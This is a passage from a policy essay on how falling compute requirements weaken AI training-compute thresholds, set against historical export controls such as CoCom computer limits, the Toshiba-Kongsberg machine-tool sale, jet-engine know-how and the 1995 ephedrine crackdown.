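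Meanwhile, the price of older capabilities fell sharply. Two years after GPT-3's release, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. Mosaic was selling training services, which is a reason for some caution, but the claim is consistent with other evidence.

A control on the frontier can rely on the first trend, but the second can weaken a control on a fixed capability. For a fixed capability, the useful measure is how much the compute needed for it falls each year.

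### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of this number range from about 3x to 60x a year, mainly because researchers measure different things.

The lowest estimate of the fall, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study compared hundreds of language models by how well they predicted text, and attributed to better algorithms any improvement that extra compute could not explain. Gundlach and colleagues give its cumulative result as a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5x a year on average. They also report Whitfill's argument that the method attributes to algorithms some gains that came from compute, because developers with better algorithms also tended to use more compute. His correction might reduce the total about tenfold, which would still leave an average of about 2x a year.

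A later estimate uses test results instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models take all the same tests, so the researchers fitted a capability C to each model and a difficulty D and slope a to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score about 83 per cent on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. With every model on one scale, the researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year, with wide uncertainty. The method reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, which they acknowledge is not realistic. It may also overstate the capability of recent small models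 if their developers prepared them for well-known tests.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, which in December 2025 put the rate at 16x to 60x a year for developers catching up with a capability that someone else already has. These developers may well move faster than the field as a whole, since they know the goal is reachable and can use published methods, better data and sometimes the leader's own model. Most targets of a control are in the same position, so this kind of estimate is probably the most relevant, though its wide range suggests it is also the least settled.

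Suppose a capability needs a training run of 10^26 operations today. A run of 10^24 operations would have cost about $1 million at early-2024 prices, a hundredth of the cost of the larger run. By the earlier formula, a developer that can afford only the smaller run must wait ln(100) / ln(r) years to reach the capability. The last column of the table assumes that a constant budget buys twice as much computing every two years.

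| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years if computing also gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The uncertainty about the rate therefore changes the wait by about three years. Even at the slowest rate, the lifetime is short by the standards of fissile material or EUV machines.

### Whether small developers get the full saving

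These calculations assume that better algorithms help a small run as much as a large one, but Gundlach and colleagues doubt this. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with individual improvements removed and measuring how much more compute each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined saving was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the individual savings.

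The transformer was different because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the researchers attribute most of the gains they could explain to the transformer and to a later correction in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Someone measuring efficiency at the frontier would therefore have recorded progress even in a year without new ideas, because companies were training larger models.

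If this is right, past efficiency gains went mostly to developers with a lot of compute, and a small developer would have to wait longer than the table suggests. But the largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the conclusions about frontier models require a very large extrapolation. The experiments also cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. Much of the recent progress came from later stages and from better data, which a follower can copy or buy. The result is a good reason to distrust a single yearly rate, but it would still be risky to assume a slow one.

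### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training lets every developer do more, including the leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given investment buys better performance, so those who already had a capability can move on to a better one.

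Suppose a leader can use 10^26 operations and a follower 10^24, and the compute needed for any given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, the same compute can do what would have taken 27 times as much at the start. If the leader also increases its compute fivefold a year while the follower's stays the same, the leader's compute advantage grows from 100-fold to 12,500-fold over those three years. The follower still reaches the leader's original capability after 4.2 years, even though the gap between them has widened.

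The leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a better one would now be of very little use. Once the leaders reach that point, cheaper training helps only those behind them. Pilz and colleagues add that in some contests, such as financial trading, a slight lead can still bring most of the reward.

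### Whether a lead leaves time for defences

Supporters of compute controls often respond to the access effect by arguing that large developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first. These developers can test for it, warn the government and use their better models to build defences before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where an advanced model could find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

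This is a good answer for harms that depend on relative capability, but a much weaker one for harms that depend on absolute capability. A model that can help design a toxic agent remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, unless the better model provides a cure, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always could. Some defences also take longer than others. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new drug needs trials and factories however quickly a model designs it.

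Some dangerous capabilities may never need a large training run. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the American threshold. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could contribute to weapons development. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, so compute thresholds would cover most of them but probably not all.

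How much time defenders have depends on how quickly others catch up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since 2023. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the lag at about one year. Benchmarks probably understate the lag, because developers can tailor models to the tests and those models may do worse on work that no test covers, but even a year is a short time to prepare a society for a new kind of weapon.

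The lag is much shorter than most of the waits in the table because many open-weight developers also spend heavily and increase their compute every year. When one publishes its weights, everybody else gets the capability without training anything. For a terrorist group or a poor state, the relevant date is therefore the first open release, which may come years before it could afford its own training run.

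A compute threshold could still help here, because a company that publishes a model near the frontier has usually carried out a large training run, which a government can find. That government could require tests before the release or forbid it. But it could do this only within its own jurisdiction, and a single company elsewhere could make the capability available to everyone.

### Getting the capability without the run

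A developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of the larger model's ability with much less compute. The larger model still required a large training run, but somebody else paid for it. The European benchmarks and indicators may identify some of these smaller models, as Fenwick suggests, if officials test them.

Extra computing at the time of use can also make up for a smaller training run. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and do better the longer they work. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as one above it if it used enough computing to answer. The gain is limited because new methods are often necessary before more computing helps. A GPT-4 user, for example, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computing. A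 rule that counted computing at the time of use would have to cover what each user does with a model, which is far harder to supervise than a few hundred training runs.

Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites, which makes the run harder to detect but does not reduce the compute it needs. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to research that Ansari cites, but nobody yet knows whether the method can keep up with frontier models. A control based on counting chips would remain more effective against distributed training than one based on detecting data centres.

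Controls fail most completely when someone copies the finished weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Training also produces copies on many machines, and nobody can reliably prove to another government that a developer has deleted them all.

For these reasons, controls on a training run are useful mainly before the model exists. After that, the expensive input has already been used, and controls would have to apply to the model file.

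### Barnett's closing window

Barnett asks what governments would have to keep under control now to be able to stop AI development later. He works for MIRI, whose position is unusually firm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and favours building the capacity for an international halt. Barnett's list of obstacles can be useful even to readers who reject that forecast, because milder restrictions would face many of the same obstacles.

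One proposed agreement would require states to prohibit AI training above a compute threshold, which no law now in force does. States would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient or easier to spread across sites.

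Barnett then lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
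| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and more computing at the time of use; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of a model that can operate and spread on its own |

These are one researcher's judgments, and he gives no scale for them, but the pattern is plausible. Everything in the last row is knowledge or software, which people cannot unlearn or call back. Most of the physical losses are only difficult to reverse, because a determined government could in principle find the chips again. The Bucy task force made a similar distinction fifty years ago when it called the release of know-how irreversible.

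Better algorithms cause two problems for a prohibition. A dangerous model may come to need less compute than the threshold allows, so governments must lower the threshold. The forbidden training run also fits on fewer chips, so they must monitor smaller groups of chips. On the earlier assumption about H100s, a capability that needs 100,000 chips for a month today would need about 1,200 after four years if algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, 77 at 6x, and one or two at 16x. Inspectors who can watch 100,000 chips in one place could not easily watch every group of 77, many of which would belong to universities, hospitals and small companies.

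Technology for monitoring chips may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3x a year, it would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. Governments would then need meters on far smaller clusters than the meters' designers had in mind.

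Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research. Governments might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this could be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, and a secret programme that recruited them would attract notice. This monitoring would stop working if researchers moved to a country outside the agreement or if AI systems became able to do the research themselves.

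This proposal exposes the main weakness in the case for controlling compute. Large training runs were an attractive target because governments could restrict a few expensive, visible projects and leave ideas alone. If better ideas steadily reduce the size of the run needed, a permanent control on runs also requires a control on ideas, which are the easiest target to copy. How long the control on runs lasts would then depend on the much weaker control on ideas. Research limits would also be far more intrusive than anything in the nuclear regime, which never had to stop physicists from steadily reducing the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

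Barnett may be too pessimistic about shorter periods. A government that wanted two years to prepare for a particular capability would not need to monitor 77-chip clusters if it set the threshold well below the compute that the capability needs today. If that requirement falls 3x a year, a ninefold margin lasts two years, though at 16x a year it lasts less than ten months. He also acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early on measures that keep options open, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, which would also be useful under milder policies.

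### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

Sara Hooker makes a more basic objection: compute was never a good guide to risk. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link is uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Hooker then headed the research group at Cohere, an AI developer that turned her argument into a policy brief, *The Limits of Thresholds*. When she wrote, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and no model in use exceeded the American threshold, although existing models already did harm.

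Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it may seem, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. It is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in that text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one. Still, as she says, better data and extra training after the first stage do reduce the compute needed.

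*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, replies that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both claims can be true, because compute can reliably identify the few most capable models in a given year and still be a poor guide to which models are dangerous over a decade. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes roughly this view. It treats compute as one regulatory tool among several and suggests studying "effective compute", which would also account for better algorithms.

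Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. Forecasts of how many models a fixed threshold would cover support the adjustable threshold. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and two exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the source of those counts, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above the American one. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would instead capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. The paper's data stop in 2023, so the totals are rough, but the fixed thresholds clearly cover more models every year.

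A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the regulator's workload steady but stops covering older capabilities. If those runs grow 5x a year, the threshold is 125 times higher after three years. A threshold meant to control a fixed capability would have to fall by a factor of 27 over the same period if the compute needed for that capability falls 3x a year. Two thresholds that started at the same number would then be more than 3,000-fold apart, so no single number can serve as both for long. Hooker's proposal suits a government that wants to monitor the most advanced models, while Barnett's suits one that wants to stop a particular capability from spreading.

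Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulation apply to the companies that build frontier models, rather than to individual models, and cover all their work, whatever its size. He points out that developers change their models almost weekly, and that many thresholds would have missed the first models trained to reason at length, although these were plainly at the frontier. A company is easier to track than a compute threshold that keeps changing. But this approach also covers only the leaders, so it would miss a small group that reproduces a four-year-old capability with a hundredth of the compute.

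## How earlier controls on cheapening and stubborn items fared

Governments had to revise outdated computing thresholds long before anyone proposed such thresholds for AI. The United States raised its limit on computer exports seven times between 1992 and 2002. These limits grew out of CoCom, the West's export-control committee during the Cold War. CoCom restricted both goods that got cheaper every year and goods that stayed hard to make, so its history allows a rough comparison of the two.

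### A committee without powers

CoCom started work in Paris in January 1950. By 1989 its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept three lists, for nuclear items, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. A member could sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet bloc only if every other member agreed.

Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that CoCom had little power to enforce this rule because it rested on no treaty and could not punish a member. Each government enforced the lists through its own customs officers and police, and decided whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the French already supplied similar machines. CoCom rejected the American request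 because France had never admitted to its own sales.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that controls of this kind weaken with age. CoCom's lists grew partly because almost any advanced industry can help an army. American officials also added items to punish Soviet conduct, such as the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, and members of Congress attacked any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list.

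Enforcement got worse in the 1970s, when members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. One exception let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and these probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired about 75 per cent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services.

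Allies defied Washington most openly over a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European companies using American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

None of these problems depends directly on the cost of the controlled item, but falling costs make them worse because an unchanged list then covers more and more ordinary goods. A fixed limit on chips has the same effect.

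### How far the Soviet Union fell behind

The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and still lagged in computing and microelectronics. Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about controls but report several estimates that favour controls. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was probably an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

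The two Pentagon estimates are hard to reconcile. If the lead was at least ten years in the mid-1970s, either Mountain's figure covers only the part he credited to controls, or one of the estimates is wrong. Both also suited the people who made them, since Mountain was defending a programme he ran and the Pentagon in the 1980s wanted stricter controls.

Still, a lead of a few years matters more in a fast-moving field. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a country four to six years behind gets between 1/4 and 1/8 as much computing for its money, and a country 10 to 12 years behind gets between 1/32 and 1/64. A leaky control on electronics could therefore have had a large military effect, as long as Western firms kept improving their products.

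The Soviet economic system also slowed the adoption of new technology, because managers had to meet production quotas and a new process could make them miss the quota. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". In microelectronics, the technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* similarly treats a country's own organisation as more important than trade restrictions. By contrast, Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a critical role in the West's success.

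These explanations are compatible. A country that copies badly has to keep buying, so restricting sales hurts it more. This makes CoCom a poor guide to controls on China, whose companies copy and improve foreign technology much better than Soviet ones did.

### Seven higher limits in ten years

American rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and selling one above the limit required a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the limits in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The later rows of the table give the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

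| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer; few existed, and American firms made almost all of them |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer machines and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Computing technology had spread worldwide, and the Cold War was over |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Foreign suppliers offered comparable machines |
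| February 2000 | 20,000 | Wider availability again |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Wider availability again; the separate limit for military buyers ended that year |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but the law required him to keep a limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors were about to go on sale |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. Officials also had to revise it more often. The 1996 limit lasted three and a half years, and the next five changes came within two and a half years. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many exceeded the 1996 limit for Chinese buyers.

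The main suppliers disagreed about how fast to relax the limits. In 1993 the United States raised its limit under a supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. By 2002 American officials were arguing that other countries would supply the new servers if American companies could not, according to IT World Canada.

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several permitted machines into a cluster. *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, criticised the government's case for both increases in 2000 because it covered only individual computers, although foreign buyers could already build clusters that exceeded the new limits. The auditors also found that officials had based the increases on what was available, without establishing which military uses they needed to prevent.

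Some of those uses needed little computing. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, and from 1996 a civilian buyer in China could import a machine seven times as fast without a licence. Other uses needed more than a fast computer. To simulate a nuclear explosion well, a country needs data from real tests. Only a few countries have such data, and they all guard it.

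Enforcement was weak even while the limits still mattered. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiation, it agreed to move them to a commercial centre. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military institute, which returned it in 1997. By January 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of which were no longer advanced enough to be worth controlling.

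Higher limits at least reduced the paperwork. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. In December 2003 the United States lifted its licence requirement on computers up to 190,000 MTOPS for all but embargoed and sanctioned destinations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). Two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, replaced MTOPS with a new measure. Although the control never formally failed, it stopped restricting any fixed level of computing.

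### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

Milling machines that cut metal along many axes at once were much harder to make than computers were to buy. Shipyards can use them to give large propellers a very smooth shape, which makes submarines quieter. CoCom barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes.

The Soviet Union wanted such machines after it learned from John Walker's American spy ring that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviets four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that they were a simpler, permitted model. Kongsberg,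 a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls under a similar false description. A second contract, in 1983, added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. The first two nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983, and the five-axis machines were running by late 1984.

In 1986, American officials confronted Japan with intelligence about the sale, and Japan twice rejected it. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Japan admitted the violation only between May and July 1987. By then it was too late to prosecute the sale itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988 for later shipments of parts and software.

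The sales brought in about $28 million. King's College London cites claims that they cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range that mainly reflects how little anyone knew. Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was a clear improvement, so the machines probably sped up a change that was already under way.

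We don't know how long the control delayed the Soviet navy, because nobody has established when the navy could first have used such machines or how soon Soviet industry could have built them. The control failed while the machines were still difficult to make. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that a Norwegian inquiry also pointed to suppliers in other countries, including Britain. The Soviet navy needed only a few machines, since one can cut propellers for many submarines.

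### Turbine blades

The hot section of a jet engine is the combustion chamber and the turbine behind it. In a modern fighter engine, the gas entering the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. Manufacturers cast the blades with narrow channels for cooling air and coat them with ceramic. Since the early 1980s they have also grown many blades as single crystals, because hot metal under tension tends to crack along the boundaries between crystals. Western governments restrict this know-how, and engine makers guard it as a trade secret.

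China's experience with a licensed engine suggests how hard it is to learn to make jet engines. In 1975 Britain agreed to let China build the Rolls-Royce Spey, a fighter engine from the 1960s, and Rolls-Royce trained Chinese engineers. By about 1980 they had assembled test engines largely from British parts. China did not produce the engine entirely from its own parts until about 2003, although for much of that time it had few aircraft that needed one.

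China began developing a more modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the mid-1980s, at about the time the broadly comparable American F110 entered service. The WS-10 reached Chinese squadrons in numbers some 25 years later, around 2010, and the early engines were unreliable. China kept buying Russian engines for some of its most important fighters for roughly another decade. In 2023 a Chinese J-20 fighter reportedly flew with two WS-15s, a newer engine meant to match an American one in service since 2005.

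The gap seems to have narrowed through decades of spending, production experience and study of foreign engines, rather than through a single leak. But export controls caused only part of the delay. China took more than 20 years to master the Spey engine with its maker's help, so it would probably have been slow to master better engines even if nobody had restricted them.

The restrictions also did much less to keep good engines out of Chinese aircraft. Western governments cut off military sales to China in 1989, but by 1992 Russia was supplying it with Su-27 fighters that had modern engines. China's own industry needed decades to make a substitute. Civil aviation remains more dependent on the West. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Franco-American engines. The United States suspended exports of those engines in 2025 and restored them weeks later during trade talks.

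### Two suppliers of ephedrine

Nobody directly measured the effect of a control in any of these cases. Economists came much closer when they studied an American action that restricted an input to illegal drugs, though it was not an export control. Methamphetamine producers made much of their drug from ephedrine, a chemical used in medicines. A new federal law let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ephedrine and similar chemicals used to make methamphetamine.

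The action was large and sudden, so *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) could compare drug prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after it. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

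The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests nearly recovered within 18 months, as producers found other sources and turned to pseudoephedrine, a closely related chemical in cold medicines. In the earlier formula for delay, the control's multiplier on the price fell threefold in four months, a rate of 27-fold a year. Purity took over a year longer to recover than the price, so someone watching only prices would have thought the shortage ended much sooner than it did.

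This is unusually good evidence that a control on an input can work and then stop working quickly. The drug makers had no state support and no laboratories to develop a replacement, but they only needed another source of a fairly ordinary chemical. The effects of other restrictions on drug ingredients have lasted from a few months to seven years. Those that failed often covered chemicals that producers did not use, or left an easy alternative.

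### Comparing the cases

The table sets these cases beside fissile material, EUV machines and large training runs.

| Item | Cost trend | Suppliers | Years until a workable copy or substitute | How the control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | Falling fast | Mainly the United States and Japan | Under 4 for each limit | Officials raised the limit and then replaced the measure |
| Ephedrine (1995) | Ordinary chemical; no clear trend | Two firms with over half the supply | 0.3 for price to recover, about 1.5 for purity | Producers found other sources |
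| Training compute for a fixed capability | Requirement falls about 3x a year or more | Several leading developers | About 0.25 to 1 for open models | No ban has taken effect |
| Multi-axis milling machines | Unknown, probably slow | Firms in several countries | Unknown; the Soviet Union bought them | Evaded from 1981; CoCom dissolved in 1994 |
| Jet-engine hot sections | Probably slow | A few Western firms, and Russia | About 25 for a comparable Chinese engine; 3 for a Russian one | Still in force |
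| Fissile material | Falls 1.5–3% a year per unit, 6–7% for the smallest programme | 6 to 59 countries for each dual-use good | 4 for the Soviet Union; 34 for Iran, from first drawings to 60% enrichment | Still in force, but capable states can build plants |
| EUV machines | Price rising; outsider's cost unknown | One | No working chip known after about 7; 3 for 7-nanometre chips on older machines | Still in force |

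The table partly supports the preference for controlling inputs that stay expensive. Buyers overcame the controls on computers and ephedrine within a few years, while China needed decades to make a comparable jet engine and still has no production EUV machine. But the contrast is much weaker if substitutes count as well as copies. China had Russian engines within three years, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips three years after the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale. The 1996 computer limit lasted at least that long.

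The figures also start from different events, and none of them measures the delay that a control added. The Soviet Union's four years run from the first American bomb, Iran's 34 from its first centrifuge drawings, and China's 25 from when an American engine entered service.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from other possible causes. The price of EUV machines is rising, only one company makes them, and an ally cooperates with the ban, and any of these could explain why the ban has held. The milling machines were hard to make but had several suppliers, and some got past the control. Ephedrine had concentrated suppliers but was easy to replace, and the market recovered within 18 months. These last two cases suggest that neither difficulty of manufacture nor concentration of suppliers is enough on its own to make a control hold, but there is only one case for each.

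The targets also had different goals. Drug makers wanted to stay in business, the Soviet navy wanted a handful of machines, and China wants a whole industry. The Soviet Union obtained both computers and milling machines despite CoCom's restrictions. That case comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same allies restricted both items against the same target in the same years.

Hindsight affects the choice of cases too. Jet engines are an obvious example of an item that stayed hard to make because China's long struggle with them is well known. A machine that seemed just as difficult at first, but that a rival copied in three years, would be much less likely to appear in such a table. Analysts also judge how hard an item is to make partly by how long outsiders took to make it, so the items they label hard will tend to be those whose controls lasted. To avoid these biases, they would have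 to record the expected cost trend of many items when governments first restrict them, and then wait to see which controls last.
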